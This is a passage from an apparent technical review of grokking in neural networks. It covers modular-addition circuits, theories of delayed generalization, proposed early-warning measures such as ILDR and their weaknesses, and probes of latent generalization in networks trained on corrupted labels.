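Take 2 + 4 modulo 5 with *k* = 1, so that each step of 1 is 72°. The number 2 is at 144°, with cosine −0.809 and sine 0.588, and 4 is at 288°, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The identities give a cosine of 0.309 and a sine of 0.951 for the sum. That is the angle 72°, where the number 1 sits. The scores are:

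| Possible answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(*w*(2 + 4 − *c*)) | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 |

With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would give two wrong answers scores of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's score of 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied added up the scores from five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Different wrong answers come close at each frequency, and only the right one scores 1 at all five.

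A weighted sum of those five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. These interventions are stronger evidence because they show that the network used the sines and cosines, whereas a probe could have shown only that they were decodable.

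Other networks learn similar solutions. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that a few frequencies dominated in a transformer and two simpler networks, each trained once. The number of frequencies varies. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks adding modulo 31 needed 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95% of their accuracy when trained in the standard way, and 9.3 under a different learning rule.

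### Two losses and three phases

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was already present at earlier checkpoints. They used two versions of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Restricted loss is calculated with only the five key frequencies kept in the output scores. It falls as the algorithm becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is calculated on the training data with only those five frequencies removed. Stored answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing five should have little effect on them. Excluded loss is therefore low while the network relies on stored answers, and rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

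The two curves divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one procedure. The circuit for the rotation algorithm formed over 8,000 epochs, while the ordinary training curves showed almost no sign of it. During those epochs, the network gradually stopped answering its training examples from the stored table and began computing the answers with the rotation algorithm. This is the main evidence that internal measurements can track a change that accuracy doesn't show.

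The growing circuit doesn't improve held-out accuracy at first because the network adds the circuit's scores to those from the stored answers. On a pair outside the training data, the stored answers contribute large scores for wrong sums, which outweigh the score for the right one. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) separates the two contributions and shows the memorizing one fading as the generalizing one takes over. Weight decay removes the stored answers, and in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the total size of the weights dropped sharply during cleanup.

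*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) repeated the measurements on 29 networks that grokked, with a checkpoint every 250 steps. On average, restricted loss was halfway through its fall 1,966 steps before grokking, and excluded loss was halfway through its rise 1,026 steps before. Not all internal measures change this early. In the same networks, the number of directions needed in the embedding matrix, which turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, was halfway through its fall at about the moment of grokking.

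How far restricted loss leads held-out loss also depends on the task. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to judge whether two numbers are both odd or both even. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before held-out loss, although the plateau lasted thousands of epochs.

### Why the general solution wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that training replaces the stored answers, even when they already give almost perfect training accuracy, because the general circuit gets the same result from smaller weights. Raising the right answer's score can always reduce the training loss a little further, but this usually takes larger weights, and weight decay shrinks them. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. When two circuits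 both fit the data, training with weight decay gradually strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other.

A memorizing circuit has to store every new training example, so it should become less efficient as the dataset grows, while a circuit that does addition can stay the same. To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on so much data that nearly all of their output came from the rotation algorithm. The memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach a given output score when the dataset was larger, and the others did not.

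Efficiency explains which circuit the network ends up using, but generalization is delayed only if the general circuit also forms more slowly. Varma and colleagues illustrated this by simulating two lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and one correct only on the training data, and letting training adjust the strength of each. Held-out loss fell along with training loss when both tables could grow equally fast, and it never fell when the general table was the less efficient one.

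The theory implies a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Below that size, memorizing takes smaller weights than adding, so a network that has already grokked should go back to memorizing if training continues on too little data. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it "ungrokking". They trained networks on every pair, then continued with only a subset of them. Below a certain subset size, held-out accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero. The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts, since weight decay strength doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient. Ordinary forgetting doesn't explain this well, because the networks had nothing new to learn.

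They also looked for networks stuck between the two solutions. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least 6 ended with partial held-out accuracy long after fitting the training data. These cases are weaker evidence for the efficiency account than the ungrokking result, because the theory allowed for them but did not require them. The ungrokking result is strong evidence because it was predicted in advance and the prediction could easily have failed.

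Still, the account is incomplete. It relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has a similar preference even without weight decay, though it would act more slowly. They don't explain why the general circuit takes longer to form.

### Competing accounts

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that grokking occurs when a network moves from "lazy" to "rich" training. In lazy training, a network fits the data by reweighting the features it started with, and its representations hardly change. In rich training, it learns new features. They argue that grokking requires a network that starts out lazy with features that suit the task badly, and a dataset large enough for the network to generalize eventually but not so large that training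 and held-out loss fall together. If they are right, a network that starts in the rich regime should show no delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. *Position* (2025) lists several changes that remove the delay, including smaller starting weights.

Another group of theories starts from the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives a small example. A model with three weights must learn to add three numbers from the single example 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any three weights that sum to 3 fit it perfectly. The weights (3, 0, 0) fit it, but they give 6 for 2 + 4 + 1 instead of 7. The perfect fit with the smallest norm is (1, 1, 1), which adds correctly. Training first reaches some perfect fit, and weight decay then moves the weights along the set of perfect fits towards the one with the smallest norm.

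In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) used the weight norm to control grokking. They produced it in networks for images, language and molecules, where it doesn't normally appear, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) connects the norm to the lazy-to-rich account, in which training quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly to a rich one with a smaller norm. These theories overlap a good deal, and the efficiency account also depends on the size of the weights.

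A falling norm isn't necessary, though. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) shows that some networks fail to grok because their output scores become so large that rounding errors prevent further learning. With a modified softmax that avoids this problem, networks grokked without weight decay and without the usual rapid fall in norm.

### Changing the suspected cause

Experiments that change a suspected cause can test these theories better than more training curves. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, first let networks train freely and recorded the norm at which they grokked. Then they trained new ones while rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of that value. The networks grokked at whatever norm they were held at, but the time it took followed

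*T* ∝ *e*^(αρ)

with α ≈ 7.5 for simple networks across four moduli. A single rescaling hardly mattered, because training soon undid it. So the norm affects the timing strongly, but no particular value is a requirement.

A follow-up by Truong (2026), *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, shows that most of this effect comes from the larger output scores that larger weights produce. Holding the norm 15% higher raised the median time to grok from 3,675 steps to 12,600 for modulus 59. Truong then kept the norm high but divided the scores by a constant before computing the loss, to bring them back to their original scale. This removed 83% of the extra delay for modulus 59 and 89% for modulus 97. With squared error as the loss, the norm had a smaller effect, which didn't come through the scale of the scores.

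Lin and Wang changed weight decay for short periods at different points on the plateau, then restored it and measured when the network generalized. They did this 239,260 times, starting from 70 training runs on three tasks. Early in the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent relation to when the network generalized. Later in the plateau, stronger weight decay reliably made the network generalize sooner, and weaker weight decay made it generalize later. This pattern appeared while held-out accuracy was still at chance. On the odd-or-even task, the norm had also stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau, so the network had changed in some way that neither accuracy nor the norm showed.

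None of these experiments changed the circuit itself, though *Grokking as a Subspace Search* comes closest. It uses only the mathematics of the task to compute which subspace, or set of directions, the general solution will occupy. When networks received that subspace at the start, the median time to grok fell from 64,050 steps to 150. When the experimenters removed it, the networks never grokked, and their accuracy stopped at a ceiling calculated in advance. This is the most direct evidence so far that the delay is mostly the time it takes to find the right representation. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) also supports this explanation, since copying the input representations from a smaller, weaker network nearly eliminated the sudden jump.

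Starting with the right waves isn't always enough. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs of each of several set-ups for addition modulo 113, with a limit of 50,000 epochs. With ordinary starting weights and weight decay, 2 runs grokked. With sines and cosines as the starting point and weight decay, 8 grokked, after about 28,550 epochs on average, but none did with the same start and no weight decay. With ordinary starting weights and a constraint that kept representations on a sphere, all ten grokked after about 1,240 epochs. That set-up changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sphere, but it shows that the scale and geometry of the network can matter more than starting with the right waves.

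*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) measures synchronization, the extent to which a network's hidden units share the same strongest frequency, or its equivalent for other operations. An earlier version of the paper called synchronization a causal precursor of grokking, but its experiment had manipulated weight decay, not synchronization. Sivasankar withdrew the claim and reran the experiments. Synchronization usually came before grokking, but memorization of the training set did so in all 179 runs that grokked, and by a wider average margin. Any quantity that changes while a network fits its training data will come before grokking. The correlation between when a network synchronized and when it grokked was also only 0.18.

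### The measures need the algorithm first

The part of Sivasankar's study that held up is a warning to look for the regular waves with the answers listed by exponent, because ordinary numerical order scrambles them. Multiplication modulo a prime is equivalent to adding exponents. Modulo 5, for example, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 2 to the power of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying 2 by 4 means adding their exponents, 1 and 2, to get 3, which is the exponent for the answer, 3.

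Sivasankar applied the same measure to the same activations from 60 networks trained on multiplication, once with the answers listed by exponent and once in numerical order. The measure detected lasting synchronization before grokking in 49 networks with exponent order, but in only 2 with numerical order. Part of this gap came from using a fixed threshold, since untrained networks already scored higher in exponent order. After a correction for this, synchronization still tended to appear first in exponent order. A researcher who didn't know to list the answers by exponent could have concluded that nothing was forming.

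Restricted and excluded loss depend even more on prior knowledge. Nanda and colleagues found the five key frequencies in the finished network and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. Another run may use different frequencies, so even someone who knows the algorithm can't compute the same curves during training. Barez and colleagues note that most progress measures are retrospective in this way. Nanda and colleagues also point out that their measures took a lot of manual work, apply to one task, and can't predict when the jump will come.

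The mathematical theory often depends on already knowing the solution too. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticizes earlier analyses of modular addition for assuming sines and cosines from the start, because a network's ability to add with them doesn't explain why training finds them. It tries to derive them from the statistics of the training data instead. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* comes closer to prediction because it identifies where the network will end up before training begins, but it can do this only because the task's mathematical structure is known. These measures can confirm that a known mechanism is forming, but when nobody has worked out a task's rule, there are no known key frequencies to keep or remove.

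## Can an internal measure give warning before held-out accuracy moves?

A warning is useful only if someone can compute it while the network trains, without already knowing the algorithm it will learn. Researchers have proposed several such measures. They usually judge them by lead time, the number of training steps between an alarm and the change it should predict. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, defines it as

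lead time = *t*(event) − *t*(alarm)

An alarm goes off when the measure crosses a threshold, so lead time depends on the threshold as well as on the network. A more sensitive threshold gives earlier alarms but also more false alarms, in runs where the event never happens. Howe therefore uses one set of runs to choose thresholds that give false alarms in at most 5% of the runs that never generalize, then measures lead time on other runs.

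Whether an alarm counts as early also depends on how we define the change in held-out accuracy. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports a run in which held-out accuracy first passed 98% at step 900 but did not stay high until step 11,900. An alarm at step 5,000 would be 4,100 steps late if the change is dated from when accuracy first passed 98%, but 6,900 steps early if it is dated from when accuracy stayed high.

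Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to predict whether a network would grok, but not when, in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*. They noticed that the training loss of networks that later grokked tended to oscillate early on. They trained networks with many combinations of weight decay and learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and mapped the strength of the oscillations over the first 400 steps and held-out accuracy after 10,000 steps. The two maps looked similar, so early oscillations could save a lot of compute in a search for settings that lead to grokking. But the comparison is by eye and between settings, so it doesn't show that oscillations can distinguish two runs with the same settings.

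### A ratio of distances

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, looks at how a network arranges inputs that share an answer. In multiplication modulo 97, for example, 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 both give 6 and so belong to the same class. A network that computes the answer should give them similar representations just before its output layer. The measure, short for inter/intra-class distance ratio, is

ILDR = Inter / (Intra + ε)

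Inter is the average squared distance between the centres of two classes. Intra is the average squared distance between an example and the centre of its own class. The constant ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero.

Suppose each representation is a single number and there are two classes. If the first class is at 1 and 7 and the second at 3 and 9, their centres are 4 and 6, Inter is 4, Intra is 9, and the ratio is 0.44. If training moves the first class to 1 and 3 and the second to 7 and 9, the centres are 2 and 8, Inter is 36, Intra is 1, and the ratio is 36.

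Golwala computed ILDR every 100 steps on up to 1,500 held-out examples. The alarm went off when ILDR passed 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, a threshold Golwala had chosen on one separate run. The event to be predicted was the first checkpoint with held-out accuracy above 95%. Golwala compared ILDR with two other signals. Weight norm triggered an alarm when it fell below 75% of its value at step 3,000, and the slow-moving part of the gradient (the direction in which training pushes the weights) triggered one at 50%.

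The main experiment trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 97 with eight random seeds. Negative numbers mean that the alarm came after the event:

| Seed | 95% accuracy at step | ILDR lead | Weight-norm lead | Slow-gradient lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,300 | 500 | −200 | 2,200 |
| 1 | 5,400 | 1,000 | −300 | 2,300 |
| 2 | 5,900 | 1,300 | −900 | −6,500 |
| 3 | 4,700 | 800 | −500 | −5,800 |
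| 42 | 5,000 | 1,000 | −300 | 1,900 |
| 123 | 5,200 | 1,100 | −400 | −300 |
| 777 | 5,100 | 1,200 | −500 | −4,400 |
| 9999 | 4,200 | 700 | −500 | −4,300 |
| Mean | | 950 ± 250 | −450 ± 200 | −1,862 ± 3,532 |

ILDR led on every seed, but the measures it was compared with were weak. All three of the slow gradient's long leads come from alarms at step 3,100, the first reading after the baseline. Golwala describes this signal as growing when generalization begins and shrinking as training converges, so an alarm triggered by its shrinking should be late. *Grokfast* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2024) amplified the slow gradient to speed up grokking and did not propose it as a detector. A weight-norm threshold of 90% instead of 75% would have given an earlier alarm, and Golwala doesn't report how the leads change with the threshold.

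### How early is the alarm?

The alarm's lead time to 95% held-out accuracy overstates how much warning it gives before accuracy starts to rise, because much of that lead is the time accuracy takes to climb. In another experiment, Golwala stopped training 200 steps after the alarm. Held-out accuracy on the five seeds was then 35.2%, 31.6%, 36.5%, 7.1% and 99.3%, compared with about 1% for guessing, so it had begun to rise on every seed within those 200 steps. Stopping there saved 18.6% of the training steps on average but left four of the five networks below 37%.

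ILDR also needs labelled held-out data, and anyone who has that data can compute held-out loss. Loss is a fairer comparison than accuracy because it can fall as the right answer gains probability, before that answer becomes the network's top choice. Golwala did not compare ILDR with held-out loss, so the experiments don't show that ILDR gave any extra warning. Loss would also take less compute. One ILDR reading takes as long as 25 to 41 training steps, depending on which of Golwala's timings one uses.

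Results from other settings, with one run each, show how much the lead varies:

| Setting | 95% accuracy at step | ILDR lead | Weight-norm lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 4,400 | 400 | −700 |
| Multiplication | 3,900 | 400 | −700 |
| Division | 9,100 | 2,900 | −700 |
| 20% of pairs in training | 15,800 | 3,400 | −1,100 |
| 40% of pairs in training | 3,000 | −500 | −800 |
| 50% of pairs in training | 3,100 | 0 | −2,300 |
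| Combining permutations | 20,200 | 14,800 | 12,600 |

Golwala attributes the long lead on division to its harder algebra. A simpler reading is that the lead grows with the delay, since training on less data lengthened both. The same pattern held across four moduli, with leads of 1,800 and 2,600 steps in the two slower runs and 500 and 800 in the two faster ones. When the network trained on 40% or 50% of the pairs, it reached 95% accuracy at about step 3,000, just when Golwala took the baseline, so the alarm could not have given useful warning in those runs.

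The permutation result contradicts the claim that weight norm consistently lags. Weight norm gave its alarm at step 7,600, 12,600 steps before the network generalized. In the discussion, Golwala writes that the other indicators moved "around 12500 steps", apparently mistaking their lead times for the steps at which they moved, and concludes that ILDR was about 7,000 steps ahead of them, when the real gap was 2,200 steps.

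Another figure seems to be reversed. Golwala reports that the variance of ILDR fell 1,696-fold after grokking and takes this as evidence of a sharp transition, but the variance probably rose by that factor. ILDR's standard deviation as a share of its average only halved, from 121.8% to 61.6%. The variance could therefore have fallen 1,696-fold only if average ILDR had fallen about twentyfold, but average ILDR rises at grokking.

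### Changing the training at the alarm

To test whether ILDR tracks a cause of generalization, Golwala changed the learning rate or weight decay when the alarm went off. The numbers are the steps at which each network reached 95%, with a limit of 20,000:

| Change at the alarm | Seed 42 | Seed 0 | Seed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,400 | 4,800 | 5,500 |
| Learning rate × 5 | 5,200 | 4,400 | 5,100 |
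| Weight decay × 3 | 5,600 | 4,500 | 4,900 |
| Both increases | 5,300 | 4,500 | 5,200 |
| Learning rate ÷ 10 | never | 14,000 | never |
| Weight decay ÷ 10 | 15,900 | 14,400 | 18,500 |

The speed-ups are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. Seed 42 gained the most, but in the eight-seed experiment the same seed had reached 95% at step 5,000 without any change. The delays are too large to be explained by variation between runs, and they are hard to reconcile with Golwala's statement that the changes lasted only 500 steps.

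Even if the delays are real, they don't show that the alarm marks a special moment. Lowering weight decay at other times would probably delay grokking too, and Golwala did not try the same changes earlier or later. Golwala also never changed ILDR itself. Sivasankar withdrew a causal claim about synchronization that was based on the same experimental design.

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, manipulated the representations more directly. In networks learning addition modulo 97, an extra training objective pulled together the representations of examples in the same group. Examples were grouped by their correct sum in some runs, by the difference *a* − *b* in others, and into random sets of the same sizes in others. Within 50,000 epochs, 22 of 30 networks generalized when examples were grouped by sum, 14 of 15 when grouped by difference,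 and none of 20 when grouped randomly. Grouping by difference gives the wrong classes for addition but requires the same sines and cosines as grouping by sum, so useful features seem to matter more than correct classes.

The extra objective also enlarged the weights, so Howe gave 15 ordinary networks the same weight norms at every step. None generalized, so larger weights can't explain the successes. A measure similar to ILDR also rose on held-out examples during the plateau. These results are better evidence than Golwala's that the arrangement of representations matters, but imposing the correct classes didn't reliably speed up grokking. The fastest run took 2,000 epochs, compared with 5,500 for the same seed without the extra objective. But 8 of the 30 runs with the objective failed to generalize in time, while all ten ordinary runs succeeded.

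Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how evenly the variation in a representation is spread over its directions. The measure runs from 0, where all the variation lies along one direction, to 1, where it is equal in every direction. It fell below 0.609 on all ten seeds, on average 1,020 steps before held-out accuracy reached 99%. When they stopped the fall by mixing representations, they delayed grokking by 5,020 steps, or by 8,304 steps if they also kept the weight norm on its usual course. But the same fall occurred in multilayer perceptrons, a simpler type of network, that never grokked.

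Related measures can also move at very different times. Truong (2026) found in *At-Grok Is Not Converged* that the embedding matrix kept compressing into fewer directions for tens of thousands of steps after the network had generalized. An alarm triggered by the end of this compression would come far too late.

### Runs that never generalize

Every network that Golwala monitored without interfering went on to generalize, so the results can't show how often the measure would give a false alarm. An alarm set to go off at about step 4,000 in every run would also have come before held-out accuracy rose on all eight seeds.

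Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, do report false alarms. They track the probabilities that a network gives to the right answers on 100 training examples and fit a simple linear model to how these change over short periods. A poor fit sets off the alarm. They tested several thresholds on 17 new runs of modular addition, 5 of which grokked:

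| Error that sets off the alarm | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

The 95% interval for the lead of 1,068 steps is wide, from 142 to 2,426, because there were so few runs. On another set of seeds, the same rule gave no warning for any of the networks that grokked. The lead is much less impressive than Golwala's similar one because the rule also gave false alarms in half of the other runs. The method uses the network's outputs, and a version that used its hidden representations instead gave no alarm in any of the four grokking runs tested.

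Howe's forecasting study covers 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. On digits, a forecaster that combined several signals had a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay, and gave no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. The combined forecaster failed on runs with altered training, some of which held the weight norm at values where ordinary networks never generalize. The lead from weight norm alone fell to zero, while a measure of the representations alone kept a lead of at least 4,400 steps but was more prone to false alarms. In modular arithmetic, some networks built much of the right structure and still never generalized. They looked further along than networks that were about to generalize, and Howe found no forecaster that kept false alarms below 5%.

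A small change to the data split can prevent grokking without removing its apparent warning signs. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on half of the pairs for addition modulo 97. It grokked with a random split, but not on any of ten seeds when they always kept mirror images such as 37 + 48 and 48 + 37 on the same side of the split. The training loss still had the spikes that other researchers had linked to grokking. A few frequencies also stood out inside the network, though less clearly than in one that had grokked, so an alarm based on either sign could have gone off.

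Mirror images also weaken Golwala's argument that memorization can't inflate ILDR because the measure uses only held-out data. With a random 30% of the multiplication table in training, about 30% of the held-out pairs have their mirror image in the training set. A network that ignores input order could place those pairs correctly using memorized answers.

### Measuring the response to a disturbance

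On Lin and Wang's odd-or-even task, called parity matching, internal measures gave almost no warning. Restricted loss led held-out loss by only about 50 epochs, and two other measures did no better in the four runs Lin and Wang compared. The distance of the weights from their starting values levelled off early in training. The share of activity in the last hidden layer that followed the correct odd-or-even pattern stayed near zero until held-out loss began to fall.

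The network's response to brief increases or decreases in weight decay changed much earlier. At each point they tested on the plateau, Lin and Wang copied the network and its full training state ten times. They trained the copies for 500 epochs with weight decay between 4.75 and 5.25, then restored the usual value of 5.

One parity run fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% held-out accuracy at about epoch 9,600. Around epochs 5,000 to 5,500, roughly 4,000 epochs before held-out accuracy reached 90%, the effects of brief changes in weight decay began to depend consistently on the size of the change. Larger increases brought generalization sooner, and larger decreases delayed it more.

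Lin and Wang also mixed the weights of each copy with those of the original, taking each network when it reached 95%. After early pulses, the mixtures had a much higher held-out loss than either network, which suggests that the pulse had sent the copy to a different solution. After late pulses, the loss barely rose, so these pulses mainly changed how fast the network reached a solution, not which one it reached.

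A pulse is an intervention that tests how training would continue from a checkpoint if conditions changed slightly, whereas a probe or a distance ratio describes the checkpoint as it is. Two checkpoints with the same accuracy and weight norm can therefore respond differently to a pulse.

But the result isn't available when the pulse ends. To learn whether the response at epoch 5,000 is ordered, someone has to train the copies until they generalize, and by then the original would have generalized too. The test can show afterwards when the network changed, but nobody could have used the 4,000 epochs as lead time. It also needs a lot of compute. Training ten copies for about 4,600 more epochs each would take almost five times as much compute as the original run, and Lin and Wang made 3,310 copies of this run alone.

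A faster version might track the direction the weights move after a pulse. In three parity runs, the copies' paths differed clearly after early pulses but mostly overlapped after pulses 500 epochs later, when the order first appeared. Lin and Wang used this to support their interpretation but did not test it as an early warning.

They also selected their parity runs. Of 1,000 runs, 177 ended with held-out accuracy of at least 95%, and 105 showed clear grokking, with a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs followed by a fairly sharp rise. The main analysis used the first 30 of these. For a second task, in which the answer depends on only 3 of 50 input bits, they kept 24 of 508 runs. For the third task, modular addition, they used all 16 runs.

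This selection makes sense for studying how grokking develops, but it leaves out the 823 parity runs that did not reach 95% within 10,000 epochs, which could be used to check a warning for false alarms. Even a false-alarm rate of 25% on those runs would produce more false alarms than correct warnings. The pulse test can't easily use them because it measures a change in the time of generalization, which is undefined for a network that never generalizes.

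Golwala's results and Lin and Wang's are not directly comparable. Golwala measured ILDR's lead up to 95% accuracy, while Lin and Wang counted the 50 epochs for restricted loss only up to the point where held-out loss starts to fall. ILDR's lead on multiplication would be shorter, and might disappear, if measured to that earlier point. Both studies include modular addition, but Lin and Wang compared their three internal measures only on parity matching, where Golwala did not try ILDR.

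These results give no reason to expect a typical lead time, though. ILDR's lead ranged from −500 to 14,800 steps on closely related tasks, and it was usually longer when the plateau was longer. But a long plateau doesn't guarantee a long warning. In the parity runs, restricted loss gave only about 50 epochs of warning after thousands of epochs at chance. An alarm set on modular arithmetic therefore can't be assumed to give useful warning on another task, where the network may still be about to generalize even if the measure stays flat.

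## What happens inside when a model moves from general rules to memorization?

Many networks learn the general pattern in their training data early, then memorize whatever the pattern doesn't explain. This is the reverse of grokking, in which a network memorizes its training answers first and learns the rule later. The shift to memorization is clearest when some training labels are wrong, because a network can fit a wrong label only by memorizing it.

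### Networks trained on wrong labels

*A closer look at memorization in deep networks* (Arpit et al., 2017) describes how held-out accuracy typically rises early in training, peaks, and then falls as the network fits the wrong labels. The held-out labels are all correct, so the fall means that the network is getting worse at the real task.

Training might destroy the representations during that fall, or it might leave them mostly intact and change how the final layers use them. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) tested this on finished networks in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) repeated the test across training checkpoints in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*. Few people had tried this before. Alain and Bengio had avoided probing networks trained on random labels because they expected the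 results to be meaningless.

The checkpoint study covers seven combinations of network and image dataset, each trained three times at corruption levels from 0% to 100%. At 80% corruption, each training image has an 80% chance of getting a randomly drawn label, which may be the correct one, so with ten classes about 72% of the labels are wrong. The first checkpoint is the untrained network. The others come every two epochs up to epoch 20 and every five or ten after that.

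At each checkpoint, Ketha and Ramaswamy built a new probe for every layer from the corrupted training data. For each label, the probe finds the directions that account for 99% of the variation among the representations of all training images with that label. It assigns a new image to the label whose directions make the smallest angle with the image's representation. For example, if label A's representations vary only in their first number and label B's only in their second, an image with the representation (3, 4) is at 53° to A's direction and 37° to B's, so the probe assigns the image to B.

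A probe built from mostly wrong labels can still find the right class because the errors are spread across the other classes. At 80% corruption, an image labelled "7" has a 28% chance of really being a 7 and only an 8% chance of being any other particular digit. Real sevens are therefore the largest group among the images labelled "7", and a probe that describes those images as a whole can pick up what the sevens share.

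In most of the networks, the probes' accuracy rose together with the network's own held-out accuracy until the peak. After that, the network's accuracy fell a long way, while accuracy in the best layers fell less and levelled off higher. This is what Ketha and Ramaswamy call latent generalization. By the end of training, the gap was often very large. The table gives held-out accuracy in per cent for the network, followed by the probe on its best layer:

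| Corruption | Digits, simple network | Clothing, convolutional network | Photographs, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.4 / 96.9 | 77.7 / 83.6 | 67.4 / 67.1 |
| 40% | 73.3 / 96.5 | 61.4 / 81.9 | 51.5 / 62.0 |
| 60% | 54.2 / 94.8 | 43.3 / 80.0 | 34.5 / 57.7 |
| 80% | 32.1 / 83.4 | 25.6 / 73.9 | 20.0 / 43.9 |

Before training, every network guesses at chance level, but the probes already score well above chance, as they often do on untrained networks. For digits at 80% corruption, the probe did even better on the untrained network than on the trained one, so the trained network's striking 83.4% doesn't show that training built or preserved anything useful. The same was true of three other cases with heavy corruption. At lower corruption levels, the best layer of the trained network consistently beat the best layer of the untrained one, which is better evidence that a learned representation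 survived.

ResNet-18, the most modern of the networks, is an exception. At 20% corruption, no layer's probe beat the network itself. At higher levels, the earliest layers gave the best probe accuracy, and the first layer's accuracy hardly changed during training. At high corruption, probes on the first two layers of the untrained network beat the best accuracy the network reached in training. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that this may be related to the size of these layers, which produce 16,384 numbers per image. Probe accuracy that starts high and stays flat mostly reflects how easy the images are to tell apart, so it can't show whether the network has begun to memorize.

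### Passing the probe's answers to the network

Ketha and Ramaswamy also built a simpler, linear probe, with only one direction per class. A network's output layer has the same form, with one list of weights per class. They replaced the output weights with the probe's directions for the last hidden layer and set the output layer's other adjustable numbers to zero. The edited network gave exactly the probe's answers.

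When applied in the later part of training, this edit raised held-out accuracy in most of the networks without further training. In several of them, accuracy on the corrupted training data also dropped to roughly the share of labels that were correct, because the edit had removed the memorized answers and left the general ones. This is stronger evidence than the probe readings alone because it shows that the last hidden layer held a usable representation that the output weights were not using well.

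The edit didn't help ResNet-18, whose late layers held no better information than the network was already using, and at low corruption levels it made that network worse. The edit also wasn't a lasting fix. When Ketha and Ramaswamy made it at epoch 40 and kept training with the same wrong labels, held-out accuracy usually fell again, though in most cases not as far as without the edit.

The choice of probe matters a great deal. Ketha and Ramaswamy also tried logistic regression, the standard linear probe, which is trained to fit the corrupted labels as closely as possible. In most of the networks, its accuracy in at least one or two layers rose and fell along with the network's own. Anyone using only this probe on those layers would have concluded that the general representation was deteriorating. Ketha and Ramaswamy suspect that the probe does worse because, like the network, it fits wrong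 labels, which makes it less accurate on the true ones.

None of these curves gives early warning. The probe's accuracy rises with the network's and falls later and less. The gap between them widens as memorization sets in, but measuring it, like measuring ILDR, requires correctly labelled held-out images. The network's accuracy on those images would already show the fall. Saving the checkpoint at peak accuracy can also work better than repairing the network afterwards. For the digits network, the best checkpoint stayed above 90% accuracy even at 80% corruption, compared with 83.4% for the probe at the end of training.

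Disagreement between networks on new images can also be a sign of memorization, and measuring it requires no labels. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained groups of 20 networks that differed in their random starting weights. Networks trained on true labels made similar predictions on new images. Networks trained on random labels came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but they disagreed more and more on new images while each became more confident. Comparing two runs on unlabelled images could therefore reveal memorization without a probe. This comparison requires a second training run, though, and Attri and Guth tested only labels that were all true or all random. A few per cent of wrong labels might cause too little disagreement to notice.

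### A correct sum behind a wrong answer

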